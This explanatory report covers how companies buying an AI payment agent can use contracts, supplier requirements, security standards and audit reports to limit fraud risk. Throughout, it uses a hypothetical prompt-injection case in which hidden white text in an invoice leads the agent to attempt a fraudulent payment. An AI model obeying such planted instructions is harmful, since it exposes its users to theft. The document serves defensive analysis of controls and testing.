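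Audit rights let the manufacturer check whether the vendor meets the requirement, but a vendor with hundreds of customers will resist having each of them inspect its systems and will offer a SOC 2 report instead. For the payment agent, the more useful right is permission to test it by sending malicious invoices in a trial account without breaking the vendor's terms of use.

JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) sets out the minimum controls that the bank, the largest in the United States, expects of its suppliers, including terms on incident notice and subcontractors. A supplier must tell the bank of an incident, as the contract or local rules require, if it affects the bank's data or the services the bank receives. In the white line example, if the agent obeys the line but the accounting system blocks the payment, no service has failed and no data has leaked, so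 the vendor does not have to report an attack that nearly worked. A manufacturer that wants to hear about near misses has to ask for them separately. JPMorgan Chase moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, according to the document's list of changes, when it dropped a line that had required suppliers to notify it of actual and suspected fraud.

The bank's broad flow-down term requires suppliers to identify, assess and monitor their subcontractors, which must also comply with the bank's minimum controls where those apply to the service. If the payment agent's vendor signed such a term, it would be promising that the company that trained its model meets the applicable controls. The vendor would have to get the same promise from that company or bear the risk itself.

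A liability cap limits what the vendor pays when it breaks any of these promises. Suppose the manufacturer pays $120,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If a thief steals $900,000, the vendor pays $120,000 even if it was plainly at fault, and the manufacturer loses the other $780,000.

The cap also affects whether the vendor builds the control. In the earlier calculations, the draft-only setting costs the vendor $600,000 a year and saves it $150,000 in its own losses. Suppose the vendor has 40 customers like the manufacturer, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $900,000 theft that the setting would prevent and the vendor would be liable for.

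- With no cap, the vendor expects to pay 40 × 0.02 × $900,000 = $720,000 a year in claims. Avoiding these claims justifies the setting even if no buyer asks for it.
- With the cap, expected claims are 40 × 0.02 × $120,000 = $96,000. Added to the $150,000, this makes $246,000, so the vendor still needs $354,000 from insistent buyers. At $100,000 a deal that takes four of them, when without any liability it took five.

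A buyer who can change only one clause should therefore look closely at the liability cap. Few vendors would accept unlimited liability for a product that reads emails from strangers, so a higher cap for payment fraud alone is easier to ask for.

### When the model changes after signing

Ordinary software also changes after the contract is signed, but customers can usually learn what changed from the release notes. When a developer replaces a language model, the new one can behave differently in ways that neither the developer nor the agent's vendor has listed. Suppose that in March the vendor tested the agent on 500 malicious invoices, found that it obeyed ten of them, or 2%, and reported this accurately. In June the vendor switches to a cheaper model that would have obeyed 30 of them, or 6%, but the questionnaire in the manufacturer's files still lists 2%.

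| Answer in March | After the model changes in June |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's account cannot release payments | Still true, because the accounting system enforces it |
| The agent obeyed 2% of planted instructions | True of the old model only; needs a new test |
| The agent runs on a named model and version | False |
| The model's developer does not train on customer data | Depends on whether the new model comes with the same terms |
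| A filter scans invoices for hidden instructions | The filter still runs, but attacks that the old model ignored may now work if they get past it |

JPMorgan Chase requires suppliers to tell it before they make any change "materially affecting" the services it receives. Under that wording, the vendor decides whether a new model is a material change, and it could honestly regard the switch as routine maintenance. The vendor may also have little warning if the model's developer updates the model without changing its name. A clause that names the model version and treats any replacement as a material change takes the first decision away from the vendor, but it doesn't give the vendor earlier warning of the developer's updates. The manufacturer also cannot insist on the old version forever, since developers retire old models, but it can reasonably get notice and a repeat of the March test.

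The first row of the table is the most reassuring because a vendor's answer about permissions still holds after the vendor changes the model. This gives a buyer with limited time another reason to focus on permissions.

### The JPMorgan Chase letter

JPMorgan Chase is probably the private buyer best placed to change what software companies build. It publishes its requirements for suppliers, and SupplyChain Magazine (2022) noted that gaps in a small supplier's technology could disqualify it from working with financial institutions. In the same article, Eric Smith, then the bank's head of supplier assurance, recalled that ransomware attacks on suppliers during the pandemic had led the bank to add to its cybersecurity requirements.

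In April 2025 its security chief took a more public approach. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025) argued that software as a service, which the vendor runs and the customer reaches over the internet, was "quietly enabling cyber attackers". Incidents at the bank's suppliers over three years had forced it to cut some of them off, and Opet argued that competition rewarded new features over security. Opet was most troubled by the way these services connect to a customer's internal systems. The letter's example is an AI calendar tool with a token, a kind of digital key, that lets it read company email. The tool is useful, but anyone who compromised it would have a direct route to confidential messages. The payment agent is a riskier version of the same design because it has access to both email and the accounting system. Opet named AI agents among the products that spread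 the problem.

In the letter, Opet asked suppliers to make default settings secure and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work, instead of relying on annual compliance checks. Opet also argued that customers should reject the risky connections until something better exists.

The clearest response came that September in the Cloud Security Alliance's *SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF)* (2025), which defines security settings that vendors should offer their customers. In *Introducing the SaaS Security Capability Framework (SSCF) v1.0*, the Alliance wrote that the letter had highlighted exactly the problem the framework addresses, and the trade publication MSSP Alert also described the project as a reply to Opet. MongoDB (2025), a database company that itself sells online services, helped write the framework. By the end of the year the Alliance had turned it into a draft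 questionnaire for vendors, the *SSCF-CAIQ* (2025). The framework appeared five months after the letter, which is quick for a joint project, so work on it may have started earlier. Even so, smaller buyers can now take their requirements from a shared list.

It is much less clear whether products changed. *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, a May 2025 SC Media column, provides a baseline. In it, a security vendor's research team reported that only 45% of 70 popular online services met basic requirements for logging, and that nearly half made customers buy an extra licence or contact support to see security logs. The vendor had an interest in finding gaps, but the measure is concrete, and repeating it on the same services would show whether they have improved. No repeat appears to have been published.

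In December 2025 the bank updated its own requirements, telling suppliers to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program, and to run regular attack exercises. None of the listed changes mentions AI. JPMorgan Chase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) had already extended the general rules to new technologies, so an AI agent is probably covered, though the supplier has to work out how the rules apply to one. The December text made little progress on continuous evidence. The bank added the effectiveness of controls to the supplier's annual risk assessment, but removed a line that required suppliers to validate effectiveness "regularly". The December changes may have nothing to do with Opet's letter, since the bank revises these requirements routinely. JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), from March, records an earlier round of changes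 that came before the letter.

In November 2026, nearly 19 months after the letter, JPMorgan Chase disclosed that attackers had probably taken marketing data from its service providers (The Business Times, *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*). The breach shows that the bank's size had not put an end to attacks through its suppliers, but it can't show that the letter failed, because nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without it.

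### Bargaining with the companies behind the model

Opet's letter suggests that JPMorgan Chase could not dictate terms to its vendors, because a buyer with that power would have put the terms in its contracts. Opet writes that many products are now sold only as online services by a small set of leading providers, which leaves customers little choice. In terms of the earlier rule, even JPMorgan Chase accounts for only one of a large provider's thousands of deals, and appealing to other customers is an attempt to raise the share who insist on a requirement.

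Requirements are harder to impose on the developers of language models. Few companies train the most capable models, and most business customers can only accept or decline the published terms, though the largest can negotiate. The manufacturer has little leverage because it buys from the agent's vendor, not from the model's developer. If $12,000 of the $120,000 it pays for the agent is spent on the model, the developer risks only $12,000 by refusing the manufacturer's demand. The vendor has more leverage, since 40 such customers would make it a $480,000 account, but that is still small to a leading developer.

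So flow-down tends to stop at the agent's vendor. The vendor can accept the term without a matching commitment from its model provider, ask for an exemption for that provider, or choose a provider with better standard terms. Competition between developers might help with the last option. In a paper on agent security for enterprises, OpenAI advises companies, much as David C does, to limit each agent's authority and distrust the material it reads. The advice is sound, but it leaves the most important controls with the vendor and the manufacturer, who do have the power to install them.

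### Small buyers, small vendors and the cost of answering

Answering a questionnaire takes about as long for a small sale as for a large one. At 30 hours, the middle of State of AI's range, and an assumed $75 an hour, each form costs the vendor $2,250. That is just over 2% of the margin on a deal with a $100,000 margin, but half the value of a $4,500 deal. A vendor that ignores a small buyer's home-made questionnaire may have decided that the sale doesn't justify the expense.

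A small buyer therefore does better to accept a form that the vendor has already completed and add three or four questions of its own. For the payment agent, it might ask whether the accounting system itself blocks releases, who can change that setting, how the agent did in its last injection test, and which model version was tested. Joining other buyers helps more. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* presents the form to companies as higher education's preferred way of choosing technology, so a college with 800 students can send the same questions as a large state university. However, SaltyCloud reports that the HECVAT's shared index of completed assessments closed in July 2025, and each institution now has to get them from the vendor.

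Small buyers can also look for and turn on settings that the vendor added because stricter customers demanded them. If the vendor refuses to make a change, buyers can still use controls that need no one else's agreement, such as phoning the supplier.

A small vendor that answers forty questionnaires a year, at 20 to 40 hours each, spends 800 to 1,600 hours on them, or about half to nine tenths of one person's working year. In a company of 12 people, that person might otherwise have built the approval limits that the questionnaires cover. Publishing one good set of answers reduces this work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains how a vendor can submit the completed form to the Alliance's public STAR registry and obtain its Level 1 listing for AI. Level 1 is a self-assessment, so a careful buyer will still want proof, but the listing lets a small vendor answer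 most buyers' questions in advance, as AWS does.

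## Which AI security controls the main standards name and which they leave out

Buyers can copy requirements from eight main standards. The SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 cover computer security in general. ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the AI Controls Matrix, ETSI EN 304 223 and AIUC-1 cover AI. The manufacturer needs to choose carefully, because the payment agent's vendor could hold a certificate for some of these standards while the agent is still allowed to release money.

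### Who wrote the standards and who can audit them

| Standard | Written by | Audit | Latest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | An accounting firm issues an attestation | 2022, when the AICPA revised its guidance on the 2017 criteria |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | An accredited body issues a certification | 2022 edition, with a short 2024 amendment on climate change |
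| NIST SP 800-53 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Assessors can test a system against it, but NIST issues no certificate | August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | An accredited body issues a certification | December 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | No certification | January 2023, with a July 2024 supplement on generative AI |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Self-assessment, or an audit that follows the Alliance's guidelines | June 2026 (version 1.1) |
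| ETSI EN 304 223 | The European standards body ETSI | An assessor can check its requirements one by one | December 2025 |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AIUC issues a certificate after its own tests and an outside audit | 2025 launch, with a new version in January 2026 |

The current ISO/IEC 27001 and the revised SOC 2 guidance both date from around the time ChatGPT came out, so neither mentions AI agents. SP 800-53 is more recent, but it catalogues over a thousand controls and refinements for any kind of computer system.

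The AI standards vary a lot in size and purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). A certificate typically lasts three years, with a check every year. The NIST framework, which NIST is now revising, is voluntary guidance built around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It includes security as part of one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains.

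ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is the full text of the standard EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies and on a UK government code of practice. The specification that preceded it had 13 principles and 72 more detailed items covering a system from design to retirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

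### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only one of the eight specifically about AI agents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 controls. Nine are about security, and four are about reliability, including limits on the tools an agent can use. The largest group, with 15, is about accountability and consists mostly of plans, policies and records.

Two further AIUC-1 controls require guardrails against using the AI for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A manufacturer that requires an AIUC-1 certificate to protect itself from financial loss therefore also creates demand for these guardrails. In this way, a standard can bundle controls that protect outsiders with controls that buyers want for themselves. However, an agent's vendor may do little more than rely on the filters that its model's developer already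 built.

To get a certificate, a vendor first goes through a gap assessment with AIUC, which then helps it fix any gaps, according to a Cloud Security Alliance page on the standard. AIUC next tests the agent against prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits, says tests of the agent's behaviour happen every quarter. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, says auditors look at production code, configuration and logs. Sensiba won full accreditation in November 2026, after AIUC watched it audit the customer-service company Cresta, and was still one of only a few firms with that status.

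The main worry is how many roles AIUC holds. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies, whose ratings were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but only for agents it insures and only up to the amount each policy covers.

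AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to have certified. A vendor with a payment agent and a much simpler help-desk agent could have only the help-desk agent certified and put the badge on its website. A buyer has to check which agent, tools and model version the certificate covers.

Despite these doubts, the AICPA backed AIUC-1 in October 2026 by announcing a joint offering with AIUC. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA owns the SOC 2 criteria and could have added agents to them. Its use of a start-up's standard instead suggests it saw a gap in its criteria and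 wanted to fill it quickly.

### Lists of controls and required processes

SP 800-53, the AI Controls Matrix and AIUC-1 mostly list controls that an organisation should have. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly require an organisation to have a process for deciding which controls it needs, although each has an annex that lists controls.

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the payment agent's vendor would have to identify the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about each one and work out which controls that requires. It would then compare its choices with the standard's annex to check for omissions, and write a statement that lists its controls and justifies leaving out any of the annex's 38 controls. After that, it would regularly carry out internal audits and management reviews and correct any problems they found.

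Under a process standard like this one, a vendor may have to adopt controls that the annex does not list if its own risk assessment shows they are needed. For example, if the vendor concludes that a line of white text in an invoice could cause a theft, and that only a draft-only setting would reduce the risk enough, the standard requires it to adopt that setting.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor writes its own risk assessment. It could rate planted instructions as unlikely, decide that a warning in the user manual is enough, and document the decision well. An auditor might challenge this, but the audit mainly checks whether the vendor followed its process. Dhiman writes that the standard governs the organisation's processes, while what counts as high risk depends on context, contracts or the law. Two vendors can therefore hold the same certificate but have very different controls.

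A standard that lists required controls gives vendors less discretion than one that lets them choose controls based on their own risk assessment. AIUC-1's control D003, for example, requires technical controls that stop an agent's tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions. A vendor can dispute what "unauthorised" means, but it can't skip the requirement by rating the risk as low. However, lists go out of date. A firm that only follows a list may wait for the next version before addressing a new attack, while a firm with a good risk process can respond the next day.

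SOC 2's criteria describe goals, such as restricting access to information, and the vendor writes its own controls to meet them. An auditor then tests those controls. If the vendor's description of its system doesn't mention an AI payment agent's permissions, the auditor may have nothing about them to test.

Companies often use tables called crosswalks to show which clauses of one standard correspond to which clauses of another. Dhiman warns that these are incomplete and sometimes misleading. For example, a crosswalk might match D003 with the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, since both relate to dangerous tool calls. But a vendor that has done only the risk assessment might have decided to do nothing about such calls.

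### Eight controls in the eight standards

Most of the controls in the next table came up earlier with the payment agent. Separate agent identity means the agent has its own account instead of using an employee's. Sandboxing isolates the agent or its tools. Model provenance is a record of where a model came from and who has changed it.

"Named" means the standard or its official audit guidelines include the control for AI systems or agents. "Implied" means a more general requirement would cover the control if applied to an agent. "Absent" means the standard neither names nor clearly implies the control. The codes are the clauses that best support each mark.

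| Control | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | SP 800-53 | ISO 42001 | NIST AI framework | AI Controls Matrix | ETSI | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection testing | Implied (CC4.1) | Implied (A.8.29) | Implied (CA-08) | Implied (A.6.2.4) | Implied (Measure 2.7) | Named (AIS-13) | Implied (principle 9) | Named (B001) |
| Limits on agent tools | Implied (CC6.3) | Implied (A.8.2) | Implied (AC-06) | Absent | Absent | Named (AIS-11) | Named (principle 2) | Named (D003) |
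| Separate agent identity | Implied (CC6.1) | Implied (A.5.16) | Implied (IA-09) | Absent | Absent | Implied (AIS-14) | Absent | Absent |
| Sandboxing | Implied (CC6.1) | Implied (A.8.22) | Implied (SC-39) | Absent | Absent | Named (AIS-13) | Implied (principle 6) | Implied (B006) |
| Logging of agent actions | Implied (CC7.2) | Implied (A.8.15) | Implied (AU-02) | Named (A.6.2.8) | Implied (Measure 2.4) | Named (AIS-11) | Named (principle 12) | Named (E015) |
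| Live monitoring | Implied (CC7.2) | Implied (A.8.16) | Implied (SI-04) | Named (A.6.2.6) | Named (Measure 2.4) | Named (AIS-13) | Named (principle 12) | Named (C008) |
| Model provenance | Implied (CC9.2) | Implied (A.5.21) | Implied (SR-04) | Implied (A.7.5) | Implied (Manage 3.1) | Named (AIS-04) | Named (principle 8) | Implied (E006) |
| Protection of model weights | Implied (CC6.1) | Implied (A.8.12) | Implied (SC-28) | Implied (A.6.2.6) | Implied (Measure 2.7) | Named (AIS-14) | Named (principle 5) | Implied (B008) |

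Of the 64 marks, 19 are "named", 37 are "implied" and 8 are "absent". No control is absent from every standard. This weakens the claim about missing controls, because a vendor checking whether "the standards" include a control will usually find it in at least one. But the eight controls are all well known, and more specialised ones would probably be absent more often. None of the standards names phoning a supplier before changing its bank details as a control.

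The three general security standards imply all eight controls but name none. Some of these marks depend on a broad reading. For SOC 2, the sandboxing mark is based on guidance about dividing networks, and the model provenance mark on a general duty to manage vendor risks. Zeltser reads SOC 2 more strictly and places agent-specific risks outside its scope. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems. A general requirement helps the manufacturer only if the vendor included the agent in the audit's scope and the auditor treated it as a user with access rights, and a buyer can ask about both.

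**Agent identity** is the only control that no standard names. If the payment agent logs in as a clerk, it gets all of the clerk's permissions, and no one can tell from the logs which of the two changed a bank account. The general standards handle this better than most of the AI standards do, because companies have been giving accounts to software for decades. The SOC 2 guidance, for instance, covers identifying software as well as people. AIUC-1 restricts which people may use and administer an AI system (B007) and what the agent can do (B006), but an agent using a clerk's account could satisfy both controls if its actions were limited enough. The manufacturer should therefore keep its ordinary security requirements when it adds AI ones.

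**Prompt injection testing.** AIUC-1's B001 is the most direct requirement: qualified outsiders must test resistance to prompt injection. The AI Controls Matrix's security testing control (AIS-05) requires only a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and versions, which a vendor could meet without testing for prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are much more specific. They direct auditors to look for adversarial testing, and they list tests of resistance to prompt injection under the sandboxing control (AIS-13). But they also leave auditors to use their professional judgement, so a buyer who cites only the control's number can't be sure of getting the tests. NIST's core framework is also general, but its 2024 supplement on generative AI gives prompt injection as an example of what testers should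 try.

AIS-11, the one-line control on security boundaries for agents, requires different things from different companies. Auditors want the payment agent's vendor to provide a list of roles and permitted actions. They want the company that trained the model to show that the model can refuse dangerous requests, that its documentation states the limits on using it in agents, and that someone watches for signs of misuse. Both companies could pass even if the agent was allowed to release payments, as long as the vendor listed that as a permitted action. The standard requires a boundary but doesn't say where it should be, so the manufacturer has to specify that in the contract.

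The AI Controls Matrix is the only standard that names sandboxing, which it covers in AIS-13. Detailed guidelines make this control demanding, and a vendor would find it hard to satisfy with a policy document alone. Auditors first obtain an inventory of the vendor's models, tools and plugins, then compare it with technical documents and plugin directories to find anything the vendor left out. They sort the components by risk and inspect a sample, checking how each one is isolated and how much memory and running time it can use.

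The standards name logging and monitoring more often than any other controls. Even ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework include monitoring, although both omit tool limits, separate identities and sandboxing. This is probably because every AI system needs monitoring, whether or not it can act, and both documents were written before agents were common. As a result, these standards help buyers detect a theft more than prevent one.

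The ETSI standard requires proportionate protection for model weights that could be confidential. AIUC-1 requires encryption and access controls where a model is deployed, but these may not cover the copies the developer keeps for training and research.

### Madhavan and colleagues' audit of three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) tries to measure how well three AI frameworks work as security guidance: NIST's AI framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Its best-known result is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. That figure doesn't measure the share of AI risks that the framework covers.

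Five researchers read the three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They looked for "concerns", which the study defines as any recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. In the NIST document, for example, they objected to the undefined phrase "acceptable limits" and to "regular tracking" with no stated frequency. The researchers first worked alone, then met as a group and discarded any issue they couldn't agree on. This left 136 concerns, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Agreement between the researchers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

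Four experts from industry and academia then checked some of the concerns, mostly the serious ones, in surveys that took about an hour. A concern needed support from three of the four. The researchers dropped 12 concerns after the experts argued that competent staff could follow the text safely.

The metrics start with a risk score for each concern:

risk score = probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4)

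A "likely" problem (4) with "critical" effects (3) therefore scores 12 out of a possible 20. The study builds four measures on these scores.

- The Risk Severity Index is the average score. It was 10.54 for NIST, 10.10 for the UK toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of the total risk score that comes from one type of cause, such as vague wording or a missing procedure.
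- The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds up the results.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the number of concerns with a high or extremely high rating, divided by the number of all concerns. This is where the 69.23% comes from.

Two of these measures are weak indicators of security. The root cause shares within a framework always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of root causes. Concerns in NIST and the UK toolkit have four types of root cause, so the average for each is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. ALTAI's have three, so its average is 0.33. ALTAI's higher average shows only that it had no concerns of the fourth type, but the study, which reports these averages, treats it as a sign of weakness.

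The attack index has a similar problem because it mainly measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are in a few causes. ALTAI's 28 concerns are split 19, 5 and 4 among three causes. If each cause's share of the risk is about the same as its share of the concerns, the index is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the UK toolkit. A framework with 1,000 concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25, better than any of the three.

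The gap percentage is easier to interpret, but the denominator contains only faults that the researchers found. A framework with a single fault, rated high, would score 100%. One with 50 high and 50 minor faults would score 50% and look twice as good. Controls that a framework covers well don't enter the calculation at all. The published percentages also don't match the study's own counts of serious concerns:

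| Framework | All concerns | High or extremely high | Share from those counts | Published gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The study grades concerns with both a risk matrix and cut-offs on the numerical score, which might explain the mismatch. Using two methods doesn't explain why the discussion gives NIST a gap of 56.41%, or why one table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. By the counts in the table above, the three frameworks are almost equal.

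The study's list of vague passages is more useful than its metrics. A buyer who copied "acceptable limits" into a contract would have trouble enforcing it, and the researchers found many such phrases. The metrics are less useful because the researchers adapted their method from a 2020 study of security standards, whereas the AI frameworks had other purposes. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are targeting the mismatch between the documents' purposes and how some organisations use them. The audit also ended two months before NIST published its supplement on generative AI and predates AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix, so it can't show what today's buyers would miss if they used these newer standards.

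### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is working on overlays for SP 800-53 that could turn many of its "implied" marks into "named" ones. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to a particular technology or use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can modify a control, add guidance to it and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 could then secure their AI systems with procedures their staff know.

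AC-06, the control on least privilege, limits users to the access they need. In a draft annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) extends this idea to the minimum rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". Similar wording for agents would give an assessor a clear basis for asking why an agent whose job is only to draft payments can also release them.

That wording does not exist yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and the annotated outline on 8 January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. The list of controls is incomplete even for these, and NIST asks for suggestions of controls that are not in SP 800-53.

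NIST plans five volumes, in this order: an introduction, predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the quarter ending 30 June 2026, the third of its fiscal year, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline, and described the single-agent and multi-agent use cases as "proposed". Since agents come last and the first drafts appear to be late, a buyer who signs a contract in the next few months shouldn't count on an agent overlay.

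On 20 October 2026 the project's name changed from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the concept paper and the outline keep the old title. The use cases are the same, and the payment agent would now fall under "SI Agent Systems (SI Agents) – Single Agent". A buyer citing the overlays when they come out should give the publication number, NISTIR 8605D for agents, because a vendor searching for only one name could miss documents published under the other.

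## How much an audit report or certificate proves

The payment agent's vendor answers the manufacturer's questionnaire and attaches a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. How much these documents prove depends on what the outside auditors examined, how they tested it and who paid them.

### A SOC 2 Type II examination

The vendor first describes its system, meaning the software, staff, data and procedures it wants an auditor to examine. It lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work. The auditor then gives an opinion on those claims.

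The vendor also chooses what the examination covers. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it can cover from one to all five of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. In practice, vendors include security and decide which of the others to add. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation. It is the closest of the five to a payment agent's work, but the vendor can leave it out.

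Next the vendor hires the auditor, who must be a certified public accountant (CPA) under US state law. In a Type I examination, the auditor judges only whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type II examination, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The auditor interviews staff, inspects records and repeats some procedures. If the vendor promises that a manager approves every change to the agent's code, and it made 400 changes in the period, the auditor might check 25 of them for a record of approval.

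A sample of 25 changes is much more likely to reveal frequent failures than rare ones. If managers skipped the approval for 10% of changes, the chance that the sample would include none of those changes is about 0.9²⁵, or 7%, so the auditor would very probably notice. If they skipped it for only 2%, the chance is about 0.98²⁵, or 60%, so the auditor would more likely than not find nothing.

Auditors often test an automated control only once, because a program should do the same thing every time. They then check that nobody could change the program without permission. This is a sensible way to test whether the accounting system stops the agent from releasing money, but a poor way to test a language model's resistance to prompt injection, because a model can ignore a planted instruction in one invoice and follow a similar one in the next. An agent that follows 2% of planted instructions would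 pass a single test 98% of the time.

The report contains the auditor's opinion, the vendor's description and a table showing how each control was tested and the result. The auditor can still give a clean opinion when some tests failed, if the failures were minor or other controls made up for them. The table is therefore worth reading even when the opinion is clean.

### How the payment agent can fall outside the report

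Each of the following could be true of an honest report by a careful auditor:

- The system description covers the vendor's older invoicing software, and the agent is a separate product.
- The period ended in September and the vendor launched the agent in October.
- The vendor left its suppliers out, as SOC 2 allows. The report then names the model's developer and the cloud host and lists the controls that the vendor expects them to have, but the auditor didn't test those controls.
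- The report assigns some controls to the customer. If one of them is "set approval limits for payments", the auditor assumed that the manufacturer would do it.
- The table has no control on the agent's permissions, because the SOC 2 criteria don't mention AI and the vendor didn't add one.

A reviewer can find all five problems by reading the report closely, but will miss them all by checking only that it exists.

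### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit mainly checks whether the vendor followed its own process for managing AI risks. The auditors usually read the vendor's documents first, then interview staff and inspect records on a second visit. They also examine some of the controls, but their conclusion covers the management system as a whole.

The customer normally receives a page or two with the vendor's name and the scope, perhaps "development and operation of finance software using AI". The auditors' detailed findings stay with the vendor. The manufacturer can't tell from those pages whether the agent can release payments, or whether the vendor ever considered hidden text in invoices. It would learn more from the vendor's risk assessment for the agent, though many vendors will be reluctant to share one.

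The certificate covers things that a SOC 2 report can easily miss. To keep it, the vendor needs someone responsible for AI risks and a procedure for reviewing those risks when the system changes. That could matter a lot when the vendor replaces the agent's model in June. The SOC 2 report gives the buyer actual test results. The two complement each other reasonably well, but a vendor could hold both without anyone having tested how the agent responds to a malicious invoice.

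### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The vendor picks the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The manufacturer relies on the result but has no say in these decisions. A strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one, and a vendor that wants a report only to satisfy a contract has little reason to pay for extra testing.

Company accounts have the same problem. The US securities regulator, the SEC, permanently shut down the accounting firm BF Borgers, which it called a "sham audit mill". The firm's deficient audits and reviews were used in more than 1,500 regulatory filings by public companies. Pawlicki emphasises that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. That is true of the professional standards, but BF Borgers's audits were also supposed to meet high standards.

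Many vendors now prepare for a SOC 2 examination with software that collects evidence from their systems, and the software's provider often recommends an auditor. These referrals can give the auditor a stronger financial reason to issue a clean opinion. If an auditor earns $10,000 per examination, refusing a clean opinion to a client who came independently puts $10,000 a year at risk. If one provider sends the auditor 200 clients a year and prefers auditors who cause no trouble, the same refusal could put $2 million a year at risk.

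*SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, lists contract terms between tool providers and auditors that can threaten the auditor's independence. Some tool providers set a fixed deadline for the examination, or sell it as part of a package and decide the auditor's fee. A contract might make the auditor pay for access to the evidence. It might also forbid the two sides from disparaging each other, which could prevent the auditor from telling a client about a problem with the tool. The AICPA's code of conduct requires an auditor to decline or abandon the work if no safeguard can fix such a threat, but the auditor decides whether the threat is serious.

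### The AICPA's warnings about fast reports

*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) warns that dozens of tool providers now compete for SOC 2 customers, and some promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. These providers can't sign the reports themselves, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Another sign of a rushed examination is heavy reliance on inquiry, in which the auditor asks the client whether a control works and records the answer.

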